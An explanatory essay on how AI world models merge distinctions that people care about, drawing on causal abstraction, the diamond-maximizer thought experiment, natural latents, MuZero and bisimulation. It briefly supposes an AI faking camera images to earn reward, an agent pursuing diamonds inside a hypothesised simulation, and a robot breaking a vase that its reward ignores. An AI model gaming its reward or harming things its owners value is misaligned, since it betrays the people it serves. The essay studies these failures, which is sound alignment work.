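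| | x1 (cheap) | x2 (cheap) | x3 (expensive) | Approval rate for "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Share of customers at z1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Share of customers at z2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

If someone gives a customer a cheap plan, the result for that customer's claim is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which of the two cheap plans it is. To get a single figure, Xia and Bareinboim split the plan variable into the price class, which the coarse model keeps, and the specific plan within that class, which it drops. They move the dropped part into the background factors and give each cheap plan the probability with which it occurs at the customer's company.

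At z1, four in five customers with a cheap plan have x1. An intervention that sets the plan to "cheap" thus becomes a lottery with an 0.8 chance of x1 and an 0.2 chance of x2:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

At z2 the chances are reversed, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. De Blanc's map also replaces a merged state with an average, but its weights come from matching two models' predictions, while Xia and Bareinboim's come from how often each case arises.

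Their algorithm builds a coarse model from the detailed one. They prove that the two models agree on every question that can be stated in the coarse model's terms, provided interventions are read as lotteries of this kind. These questions include counterfactuals, such as whether a refused claim would have succeeded under an expensive plan.

The lottery is one of several options that Xia and Bareinboim discuss. One could take the lowest or highest figure consistent with the detailed model, but they doubt that anyone who asks about cheap plans means either extreme. One could ask which cheap plan the customer would have had without the intervention. That question has no answer for the half of customers in this example who would have had the expensive plan, and nobody can usually observe what a customer would have had. One could also use the same lottery at both companies. Since x1 and x2 are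 equally common overall, that gives 0.5 everywhere and ignores that a cheap plan from z1 is probably a good one.

Using the company solves that problem only if the data include it. In a variation, the data include each customer's hospital instead. The company determines both the plan and the hospital, so the hospital helps predict the plan but does not cause it. A lottery that depends only on recorded causes wrongly gives the same figure for both hospitals. Xia and Bareinboim extend their rule so that the lottery can also depend on background factors that the plan shares with other variables. They accept that some users may want to define the lottery differently.

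### Why the coarse model needs another arrow

In the detailed model, the company influences the plan and the plan influences approval, which a causal diagram shows as a chain of two arrows. Once someone fixes the plan, the company makes no difference to approval, because plan x2 pays one claim in ten no matter who sells it.

The coarse model loses this property. After someone fixes the plan as "cheap", approval is still 0.74 at one company and 0.26 at the other. The same chain of arrows would imply that these figures are equal, so Xia and Bareinboim add an arrow from company to approval. This arrow represents the information that the company gives about which cheap plan a customer has.

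This arrow represents no real effect, since both companies treat claims the same way under the same plan. A regulator who saw only the coarse diagram might accuse z2 of refusing claims that z1 would pay. An AI with the same diagram might advise customers with plan x2 to move to z1 and keep the same plan, which would not help them.

Similar rules apply to the other neighbors of a merged variable. If it has two effects, they become associated in a way that the coarse model has to attribute to a hidden common cause. In the cholesterol example, Disease 1 still predicts heart disease among people with a medium total because both depend on the separate cholesterol levels that the total merges.

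With the right arrows, a researcher can compute the effect of a cheap plan from observational data. The diagram shows that company affects both the type of plan and approval, so the researcher finds the approval rate for cheap plans at each company and averages the two. Each company has half of the customers, so the answer is 0.5. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the enlarged diagram contains exactly the constraints that hold among the coarse variables. But each added arrow removes a constraint, which may make it impossible to compute some effects from observational data. The researcher must also know the original diagram and which variables violate the condition, which is difficult if nobody has noticed the merge.

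### Two experiments with images

Xia and Bareinboim tested the added arrow on pictures of handwritten digits. Odd digits are red and even digits are blue, each with probability 0.9. Blue digits are light with probability 0.7, and red digits with probability 0.3. A label indicates whether the picture is red, with an error rate of 10 percent. The label depends only on color, but the abstraction function merges red with blue because it keeps only whether the picture is light or dark.

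The task was to estimate how often the label is "red" when someone makes the picture light and the digit is 0. From the stated probabilities, the answer is about 0.14, compared with about 0.74 for the digit 1. A model without an arrow from digit to label has to produce the same estimate for both digits, and the average rate for light pictures is 0.34.

Xia and Bareinboim trained three neural networks and repeated the experiment ten times. One network used the full pictures. The other two used only the shade, one with the added arrow and one without. The network without the arrow never learned the right answer, however many samples it received. The other two networks' errors fell with more data, and the shade network with the arrow had smaller errors than the full-picture network because it had far fewer variables to model. A merge can therefore help estimation if the model accounts for the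 information lost in the merge.

In another experiment, the networks generated pictures of digits. Each digit usually appeared in its own color, with zeros mostly red and fives mostly cyan. The networks had to produce three kinds of zeros. Zeros as they normally appear should be mostly red. Zeros produced when someone sets the digit to 0 regardless of color should come in all colors. Zeros that would have appeared in place of fives should be mostly cyan.

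An earlier method by Xia and Bareinboim compresses each picture into a representation and then decodes it. With 16 numbers per picture, it did reasonably well on all three tasks, but with a single binary digit it could not produce proper images. Projected sampling, which draws the missing details at random from the appropriate distribution, succeeded with a single binary digit. In another test, with representations of 1 to 256 binary digits, the older method improved gradually with size, while the quality of projected samples stayed the same.

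A single bit still cannot preserve a picture. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of an image that takes 100 bits to describe and a representation that keeps 10. Projected sampling fills in the other 90 with plausible values, which produces a convincing image but usually a different one. Sampling can likewise give an AI realistic examples of what a merged state might contain, but it cannot show which of them the AI is facing.

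### When the agent chooses the plan

The figure of 0.74 applies to the existing mix of cheap plans among customers at z1. Xia and Bareinboim do not consider an agent whose choices change that mix, but their model is enough to work out the effect.

Suppose an AI buys a plan from z1. An approved claim is worth 1 to the AI's user, and the expensive plan costs an extra 0.3. The AI values the expensive plan at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a cheap plan at 0.74, so it chooses a cheap one. Its purchasing routine then takes the first cheap plan in the company's list. If that is always x2, the user's claims succeed with probability 0.1, so the plan is worth 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the expensive plan and 0.9 for x1.

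The theorem about coarse and detailed models still holds. It concerns a lottery with an 0.8 chance of x1, and the AI has carried out a different intervention that its model describes with the same word. The error in its forecast is the difference between the two plans' effects multiplied by the change in the split:

(0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0) = 0.64.

If the two plans had the same effect, the first factor would be 0 and changing the split would not matter. The abstract invariance condition provides this for a planner. When the condition fails, a split learned from observation is reliable only while the merged state keeps arising in the same way. The fixed split in the corridor had the same weakness.

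The AI's mistake also makes it undervalue asking for help. It calculates that learning which cheap plan is better would raise its expected payoff from 0.74 to 0.9, so it would give up at most 0.16 to find out. The actual gain is 0.8, because without the answer the AI gets 0.1. An AI that relies on an outdated split will ask too few questions when the answers would help it most.

The AI would notice the error if it saw the results of its claims. If the approval rate were really 0.74, the chance of at most one success in ten independent claims would be about 4 in 100,000, so a run of refusals would soon show that something is wrong. But if the AI only lowers its estimate for cheap plans to 0.1, it will switch to the expensive plan and stay there. Its forecast will be accurate for the way it used to choose cheap plans, and it will have no reason to discover that x1 is worth 0.9. It could avoid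 this by varying how it chooses among cheap plans, because the differing results would suggest that the category contains more than one kind of plan.

### Differences that have no effect in the model

The abstract invariance condition checks effects only on variables that the model includes, so leaving variables out makes it easier to satisfy. In the second cholesterol model, a person can reach a medium total by raising HDL or by raising LDL, and the heart disease risk is 0.3 either way. A model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease therefore cannot distinguish them. Yet raising HDL gives a person a 0.9 chance of Disease 1 and a 0.3 chance of Disease 2, while raising LDL gives chances of 0.2 and 0.8. Anyone who fears one of these diseases more than the other has a reason to prefer one way of reaching the total, and the smaller model cannot represent that reason.

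People can also care about a difference for its own sake. In the study, a discarded photograph takes up as much room in the bin as a discarded blank sheet. If the robot's model tracks only stains and how full the bin is, merging the two changes none of its predictions. The merge therefore satisfies the condition, even though the model doesn't represent the owner's loss of the photograph.

A coarse model can satisfy the condition without preserving any distinctions. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) consider learning an abstraction by minimizing the disagreement between the detailed and coarse models' predictions after an intervention. They point out that a coarse model with one variable and one possible value has no disagreement with the detailed model, because it merges all outcomes into one and so can't predict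 the wrong one.

Zennaro and colleagues therefore add a penalty for lost information. They reconstruct the detailed model from the coarse one, spreading probability evenly over whatever the coarse model merged, and measure how far the result is from the original distribution. This penalty can also favor the wrong model. In their smoking and cancer example, the model with a single value has a loss of about 0.37. A model that keeps both smoking and cancer, and predicts the effect of smoking correctly, has a loss of about 0.44 because its figures come from a population with very different smoking habits. The penalty measures how well one can reconstruct the frequencies, regardless of whether the details matter to anyone. Zennaro and colleagues suggest a customized version could give more weight to important parts of a system.

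Kinney and Watson (2020) argue in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that Chalupka and colleagues' method merges some states that a decision-maker has practical reasons to keep apart, and separates others that the decision-maker could safely merge. They instead use expected utility to decide which states to merge, in the same spirit as Marschak's rule about payoffs.

Adding the person's utility to the model as another downstream variable could give a similar result within the abstract invariance condition. The condition would then include the earlier requirement on utility, but the designer would again need to know in advance what the person values.

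## The diamond maximizer and the demand that models keep human concepts

A designer could try to prevent a merge, rather than repair it, by letting the AI consider only world models that contain the person's concepts. The person's utility function would then have a definite value in every model the AI could adopt. The diamond maximizer, a thought experiment from AI alignment research, shows how this can fail.

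The AI's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Unlike happiness, diamond seems to have an exact physical definition, so any remaining difficulty doesn't come from vagueness about what the person wants.

The thought experiment starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its observations. It gives simpler programs a higher initial probability, updates the probabilities as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Reward is one of AIXI's inputs, so every program predicts it.

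Diamond is not one of AIXI's inputs. Even if a program predicted AIXI's camera images perfectly, nothing in it would mark which part of its memory represents carbon. Rewarding AIXI for images of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could fake the images.

Suppose the designers therefore restrict the hypotheses. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they allow only simulated universes of classical atoms, with up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles each. Every atom has a record with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 records that list exactly four other type-6 records, and this works on every hypothesis the agent can consider.

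### From nuclei to a giant computer

The real universe contains nuclei and quantum fields, and the agent eventually sees experimental results that depend on them. Simulations in which the laboratory simply consists of classical atoms predict different results, so the agent lowers their probabilities. A scientist would consider whether atoms have parts, but the agent can't, because none of its hypotheses contains parts of atoms.

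But some of its hypotheses contain computers built from classical atoms. Such a computer can simulate nuclear and quantum physics and send the results to the agent's camera, so a hypothesis containing one predicts the experiments correctly. This hypothesis is far more complicated than nuclear physics on its own, but the agent can't represent that simpler hypothesis, so a giant computer is probably the simplest explanation left.

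If that hypothesis were true, a diamond in the laboratory would be a pattern in the computer's memory. The agent's model still distinguishes it from a piece of graphite, the form of carbon in pencils, because the two patterns differ. The utility function does not, because it counts only type-6 atoms in the universe that contains the computer. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond there. It is unclear how it would do this, but it has no obvious reason to make diamonds in the laboratory. Every model still has a concept of carbon, as the restriction requires, but in this model the concept no longer refers to actual carbon.

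Adding nuclear hypotheses without changing the utility function would not fix this. The function would find no type-6 records in them and return some constant c. If the evidence gave the nuclear hypotheses a total probability of 0.999, the expected utility of an action a would be

0.999 × c + 0.001 × U(a),

where U(a) is the expected amount of diamond under the atomic hypotheses. The first term is the same for every action, so the agent would choose by the second. It would act exactly as if nuclear physics were impossible.

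The designers would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and to count those instead. Physics alone does not settle how to do this. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier without changing the kinds of bonds it forms, so the agent would have to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in each other. The agent could ask its programmers, though its definition of a programmer may also refer to atoms that its new model lacks.

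A real AI would probably run into the problem before it discovered any new physics, because reorganizing its model to run faster could change which part of the model represents carbon.

### Kosoy's ontological model

The atomic agent's designers fixed every detail of physics to fix one concept. Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post on the pointers problem, outlines a looser requirement. The person's concepts form an "ontological model", with its own states, a reward for each state, and rules for what actions do. The rules can be vague because the model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one, without specifying which is right.

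The AI may consider any hypothesis that refines the ontological model. Each hypothesis comes with an interpretation map ι, which sends each of its states to a state of the ontological model. If r is the person's reward function, a state s of the hypothesis has the reward r(ι(s)). The map must also translate the hypothesis's prediction for any action into one of the possibilities that the ontological model allows.

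Suppose a person's model of lumps of carbon has two states, diamond with reward 1 and graphite with reward 0. In this model a diamond always scratches glass and graphite never does. Strong heat may turn diamond into graphite, and the model allows any probability for this from 0 to 1.

| Hypothesis | Its states | Interpretation | Chance of scratching glass | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Diamond; graphite | Diamond; graphite | 1; 0 | Yes |
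| Nuclear | Carbon-12 diamond; carbon-14 diamond; graphite | Diamond; diamond; graphite | 1; 1; 0 | Yes |
| Merged | Carbon | None fits | 0.5 | No |

Under the nuclear hypothesis, the two kinds of diamond can have different chances of surviving heat, because the person's model doesn't specify those chances. The hypothesis also doesn't require a giant computer. The merged hypothesis fails because its single state scratches glass half the time, so it can't be interpreted as diamond, which must always scratch glass, or as graphite, which never can.

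More generally, ι sends each state of a hypothesis to exactly one state of the person's model, so each state has exactly one reward. A hypothesis must therefore represent two situations with different rewards as different states. This is the condition that utility be constant on every cell, now imposed on all the AI's hypotheses in advance.

A hypothesis can meet this requirement and still misclassify things. For example, a hypothesis with a single state, interpreted as diamond, would be admissible until a lump failed to scratch glass. At best, the requirement turns a difference that the model would have merged away into a hidden one that the AI can gather evidence about.

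### What the requirement costs

An admissible model has to include every distinction that affects the person's reward, whether or not it helps with prediction. In the study, combining the owner's two kinds of paper with the robot's two kinds gave four states per sheet. If a reward depends on ten independent yes-or-no facts about each object, and the AI's own model has none of them, adding them multiplies the number of states per object by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A model that stores each fact as a separate variable needs only ten more bits per object, but it also has to predict how those variables change.

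Wentworth notes that a model can store rules for generating the variables it can represent and compute only those that a decision affects. This reduces the computation needed for most decisions, though not for those that affect many things the person values.

The requirement also depends on the concepts the person starts with, because Kosoy's ontological model never changes. If someone attached a reward to total cholesterol, the AI's hypotheses could separate LDL from HDL, but the reward would still be the same for any mix with the same total.

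New cases such as carbon-14 are also a problem. Suppose the person's model has a third state, "imitation", with reward 0 and no fixed behavior. Two versions of the nuclear hypothesis could then make identical predictions, with one interpreting carbon-14 diamonds as diamond and the other as imitation, so no experiment could decide between them. If the AI initially gave the first version a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, it would value a carbon-14 diamond at 0.8 no matter how much it learned. Kosoy leaves open what an AI can be guaranteed to learn when hypotheses are indistinguishable in this way.

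Ghosts are an extreme case. If the person's model has one state for contented ghosts and another for restless ones, every admissible hypothesis must map its states to one or the other, even if its physics includes nothing like a ghost. The person could add a state for "no ghosts" and give it a reward, but only if they thought of the possibility beforehand.

Kosoy's earlier essay, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, distinguishes this case from ordinary ignorance. Someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity may never see the result, but an investigator could check it. Nobody could check the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything observable.

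### Should the AI also use human beliefs?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued in response to Wentworth's post that designers should not impose a general rule for matching one model to another, because people have preferences about how to handle a mismatch. Demski proposed that the AI use a person's prior beliefs as well as their utility function.

The argument starts with an ideally rational person. Suppose an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese, and the person doesn't trust this belief. The AI may then make plans that the person has good reason to reject, even if it has their utility function exactly right. If the person does trust the AI's learned model, an AI that started from the person's beliefs would come to trust it too, so the person loses nothing by having the AI start from those beliefs.

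Real people have many false and inconsistent beliefs, and Demski reports strong objections to an earlier version of the idea. The revised proposal concerns the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from anything one could extract from their behavior or brains. On this view, the AI should deal with ghosts by learning how people think they should respond when something they value turns out not to exist. Demski imagines a culture that justifies almost everything by the happiness of its ancestors, who it believes are still present. If its members stopped believing this, they would have to decide what to do with the customs built on it, and they could not settle that question with a reward function or better physics.

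According to Kosoy, an AI that starts from the person's own beliefs can still do better than the person because it can have different sensors and different means of acting. A programmable computer can count as one of these, since using it gives the AI access to hypotheses that the person could never work through alone.

Wentworth agrees that the ideal solution needs the philosophical work Demski describes, but expects that a general method for matching models is possible. The method would sometimes fail, as with ghosts, but Wentworth hopes it would then report that no match exists instead of returning a wrong one.

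De Blanc's translation does not report when something has no match. It still returned 0.283 for the corridor's middle cell, which had no counterpart. An AI that received "no match" would have reason to look for a missing distinction. Unreported errors are especially harmful because a planner searches for the outcomes with the highest scores. If a method misjudges only one outcome in a million but gives that bad outcome the top score, the planner will choose it.

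In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth explains this optimism. About six numbers can describe the position of a water bottle, although the bottle contains an enormous number of particles. Very little information about any small region of the world matters far away, and Wentworth expects many kinds of minds to form their concepts around the information that does. People mostly value things at this level, such as trees and windows, and care little about fluctuations in quantum fields. Wentworth adds that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, so they must already have a good idea of which things are likely to have names. That is weak evidence about AI, because babies and the adults who teach them have the same kind of brain.

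### When one variable must determine another

When a person and an AI make the same predictions, the theorem on natural latents guarantees that the AI's variables determine some of the person's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what both observe, such as two halves of a stone. The person's variable Λ is redundant if either part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The AI's variable M is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is redundant and M is a mediator, M determines Λ.

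When the variables have finitely many values, a short argument shows why. Suppose M did not determine Λ. For some value m, Λ could then be either a or b, each with positive probability. Given m, the first half of the stone has a positive chance of indicating a, and the second half has a positive chance of indicating b. The halves are independent given m, so the chance of both is

P(a | m) × P(b | m) > 0.

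But the two halves never disagree about Λ, so this is impossible. Any information that both halves carry has to be in M.

Λ does not have to explain everything the halves have in common. For example, whether a stone is diamond does not explain why both halves are equally warm, but M must explain that too.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee to cover every mediator an AI might use. The AI could use X₁ itself as M, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. This M determines Λ only if X₁ alone does. By the same argument, X₂ alone must determine Λ too. A particular AI may still have a variable for something that isn't redundant, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

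The result still holds approximately when both conditions have small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails is the majority in each. The two majorities nearly always match, so knowing the second leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. An error that small can still matter because, as with the stained paper, a small uncertainty in bits can accompany a large loss.

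### Which distinctions carry over

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to find concepts that will survive a change of theory. For the diamond maximizer, X₁ and X₂ could be the chemical behavior of two pieces of the same pure sample. Either piece's behavior identifies the element. A nuclear theory that makes the same chemical predictions and fully explains why the pieces behave alike must therefore determine whether they are carbon. The agent could find carbon in that theory without any type-6 records.

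The person would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as "carbon". If the observations include precise weights, either piece also reveals which isotope it contains, so the new theory must determine that too. The theorem doesn't specify which of these variables the person means by "carbon". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents that share such variables still have to work out which word refers to which variable.

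Some distinctions that people value fail the redundancy condition. If a rock has a small diamond at one end, only one half of the rock shows it, so an AI's mediator may leave it out. A person may also prefer mined diamonds to laboratory-made ones. If the two were physically identical, neither half of a stone would reveal its origin, and the happiness of ghosts fails the condition for the same reason.

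Other concepts depend on a human activity. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a student essay, argues that nobody would think of a chess piece as a pawn without the purpose of playing chess. Under the theorem, whether an AI forms the concept of a pawn depends on what it observes. The opening and the endgame may each show how a pawn moves, but the two halves of a carved piece of wood do not. The essay predicts that advanced AI will keep everyday concepts such as dogs but replace many physics concepts, which would make "carbon atom" a riskier choice for a goal than "hard, sparkling stone".

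The assumption that both agents make the same predictions also matters. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, gives a counterexample with two messages of a million bits each. One agent is nearly certain that the second message copies the first, and the other is nearly certain that the messages are unrelated. If each gives the other's view a probability of one in a million, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is at most about 20 bits, which is very small for messages of this length. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second agent's is empty. The post also describes a way to construct the variable that still works in this example.

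Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, covers some of the distinctions that natural latents leave out. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of a clerk at an information desk who answers visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little as possible. Eisenstat proves that two nearly optimal ways of organizing the same answers contain roughly equivalent variables. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

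A notebook can have a single tag, so the theory allows for a fact that is relevant to only one question, such as whether there is a diamond at one end of a rock. Demski warns that a near-optimal organization does not always exist and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. The two agents must also start with the same list of questions. The robot in the study would have a notebook on photographs only if someone had put a question about photographs on its list.

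## MuZero, a world model trained on reward, value and policy alone

Designers choose the quantities that a learned world model must predict, and training adjusts the model until it predicts them well. A difference between two situations is likely to survive training if it helps predict at least one of those quantities. Otherwise, it will survive only by luck or as a side effect of training.

MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, has a world model trained to predict only reward, value and policy. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learned to play without being given the rules of any game. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record average score across 57 Atari games.

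### Three predictions

MuZero has three neural networks. The first turns recent observations, such as frames of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which is a probability for each action, and an estimated value, which is the expected sum of future rewards. To choose a move, MuZero searches through sequences of actions inside this model, without computing what the screen would look like.

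Training starts from a recorded position and runs the model forward through the next five actions that MuZero actually took. The quantity to minimize is

Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖², summed over steps k = 0 to 5.

Here rₖ, vₖ and pₖ are the predicted reward, value and policy. Their targets are the reward received (uₖ), a value estimated from later play (zₖ) and the policy the search produced (πₖ). The last term penalizes large network weights θ.

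No term in MuZero's loss compares the hidden state with the screen. If two screens differ only in a detail that doesn't affect reward, value or policy, now or after any sequence of actions, the model can give both the same hidden state without changing any of its three prediction errors. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, because it drastically reduces what the model has to maintain and predict. Training doesn't require the model to merge the two screens, but its capacity is limited, and any capacity it uses to represent the detail is not available for lowering the errors.

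### Two rooms and a vase

Suppose a robot carries parcels out of two rooms, A and B, with the same layout. Each has a short path and a long path to the door. In room B, the short path has a vase on it, which the robot breaks if it goes that way. The reward function gives 8 for a delivery by the short path and 7 for one by the long path, whether or not the vase breaks. The owner agrees with those figures but would also subtract 50 for a broken vase.

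| Room | Path | Stated reward | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 8 | 8 |
| A | Long | 7 | 7 |
| B | Short | 8 | −42 |
| B | Long | 7 | 7 |

Bisimulation, which de Blanc adapted for translating utility functions, is a standard rule for deciding which states to merge. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states s and s′ may belong to the same class if, for every action a and every class C,

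r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a).

The two states must have equal rewards and equal chances of leading to each class.

Nothing earns a reward after a delivery, so the states "delivered, vase broken" and "delivered, no vase broken" meet both of the rule's conditions and can merge. From either room, the short path earns 8 and the long path earns 7, and both now lead to this merged state, so rooms A and B can merge too. Once the model merges two outcomes, it no longer needs the evidence that would predict which one will happen.

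The merged model has two states, "parcel in room" and "parcel delivered", and its best plan is always to take the short path. No plan earns more of the stated reward, but in room B this plan is worth −42 to the owner. If the owner then adds a penalty of 50 for a broken vase, the model can't apply it because neither state records whether the vase is broken.

Keeping a probability that the robot is in room B would help, if someone could supply it. When a share q of the parcels are in room B, the short path is worth 8 − 50q on average, which beats the long path's 7 only if q is under 0.02. At q = 0.5 the robot should always take the long path, which earns 0.5 less per parcel than the 7.5 earned by a robot that can tell the rooms apart. The loss from merging the rooms is this small because the long path earns only 1 less than the short path does in room A. But the original robot has no reason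 to check which room it is in, because knowing would not increase its stated reward. It takes the short path, so at q = 0.5 its owner loses an average of 17 per parcel, and would be 24.5 better off per parcel if the robot checked the room and chose its path accordingly.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) illustrates bisimulation with a dishwashing robot, whose task is unaffected by the kitchen wallpaper. Under a rule based only on reward, a vase that doesn't affect the reward is as irrelevant as the wallpaper.

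*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) sorts an older family of methods, which includes bisimulation, by what they preserve. The loosest kind, Q*-irrelevance, keeps enough to predict the return, which is the total future reward. Bisimulation also keeps enough to predict the next merged state. An observation-predictive abstraction must keep enough to predict what the agent will see. Only this last kind has to preserve the vase, and only if the robot's camera can see it.

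### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the idea behind MuZero's training. Planning algorithms repeatedly update a function v that gives each state a number. For a policy π, the update replaces the number at state s with the expected reward plus the discounted number at the next state s′:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

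where γ is a discount factor below 1. Two models are value equivalent, for a set Π of policies and a set V of functions, if they produce the same update for every π in Π and every v in V. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart.

Suppose V in the example contains only functions that give both delivered states the same number. A model that treats the two rooms alike then passes the test. If V also includes a function that is 1 when no vase is broken and 0 when one is, the correct update for the short path under that function is 8 + γ in room A and 8 in room B. The model now fails because it produces the same number for both rooms.

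Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging Π or V can only shrink the class of acceptable models. With every policy and every function in the sets, only a perfect model is left. They also bound how fast the class shrinks. If the world has |S| states and |A| actions, and the rewards are known, m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

free dimensions in the transition probabilities.

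The vase world has four states (two rooms and two delivered states) and two actions, which gives 24 free dimensions before any constraint. With m = 2, for "always short" and "always long", the bound is 24 for one function, 16 for two, 8 for three and 0 for four. A function that is a weighted sum of the others adds no constraint. At most three independent functions can give the two delivered states the same number, so a designer could add a thousand tasks that ignore vases and still leave eight dimensions free. Each combination of state and action has one of these dimensions, which is the split between a broken vase and an unbroken one.

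A second paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, relaxes the test by requiring only that a model give each policy in Π its correct long-run value. Many models can pass even if Π contains every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment. The paper proves that if some part of the state never affects these values, such as the background of an image, a model may give that part any behavior. The parcel robot's model could therefore pass even if vases never broke in it. Adding policies to Π would not change this, because a broken vase does not affect the stated reward under any policy. To rule out such a model, the designer has to add a reward that depends on the vase.

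A similar pattern appears in trained networks. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) generated images from four slowly changing quantities and a prominent distractor, then trained a model to predict one, two, three or four independent combinations of the quantities. A linear probe recovered as many quantities from the model's internal state as there were combinations to predict. Giving more weight to a single target did not make a second quantity recoverable.

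When the only target was a reward and value based on one combination of the four quantities, the probe explained about 10 percent of their variation, compared with 76.5 percent when the model had to predict all four. The result comes from artificial images and targets that are linear in the hidden quantities, so the exact one-for-one count may not carry over to ordinary rewards. It suggests that a designer who wants the model to represent the vase should add a prediction about the vase, because putting more weight on delivering parcels won't achieve that.

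### Looking inside MuZero's model

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images. The decoded stones were accurate for recent positions in Go. In the Atari games, the outlines of objects mostly matched, but the ball in Breakout was missing and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. The images got worse as the model predicted further ahead.

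The ball may be missing because the decoder failed to draw a small object, not because the hidden state lacked it. This version of MuZero scored about 359 points at Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle, so some information about the ball must have reached its decisions. The decoder can also make plain MuZero seem to keep more visual detail than it does, because training with a decoder favors hidden states that retain details plain MuZero could drop.

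Adding the decoder barely affected play. Average scores with and without it were 359 and 383 at Breakout, 4,529 and 3,733 at Ms. Pacman, and about 20 in both cases at Pong. In these games, at least, a designer could train the model to keep more information without making it play worse.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the model can evaluate behavior other than MuZero's own. The researchers trained agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. For each state, they tried every possible short sequence of actions and compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones. The errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

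He et al. then ran the search without the learned policy that normally guides it. This worked to some degree in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. They say the policy normally hides this weakness by keeping the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. That safeguard works poorly if the owner changes the reward, because the best plan may then involve unfamiliar actions.

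These errors are not direct evidence of merging, because MuZero also has less data about actions it rarely takes. The training objective may be another cause. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses of MuZero's type, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function. The paper proposes corrections, but a corrected loss would still not train the model to represent the vase.

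### Discarding the background on purpose

Some researchers train representations to merge situations that don't differ in present or future reward. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) used a method based on bisimulation, which trains an encoder so that the distance between two encoded images reflects how much their rewards and futures differ. They tested it on simulated bodies learning to move. A method that reconstructs its images generally did best against plain backgrounds, but the bisimulation method did substantially better than its rivals when natural videos played in the background.

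In a highway simulator, the method drove an average of 179 meters, compared with 123 for a learner without a separate representation. The reward counted progress along the road and subtracted penalties for steering and for the force of collisions. Zhang and colleagues report that the encoder grouped together views with an obstacle on the right, whether it was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck, and they call the difference irrelevant to the task. It is irrelevant to that reward, but most people would rather hit a wall than a car with people in it.

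Zhang and colleagues prove that the representation also works for a new reward if everything that affects the new reward already affected the old one. An encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running. It would not work for picking up objects, because it would have learned to ignore the objects. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) and *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) also present methods intended to suppress visual features that don't matter for the task.

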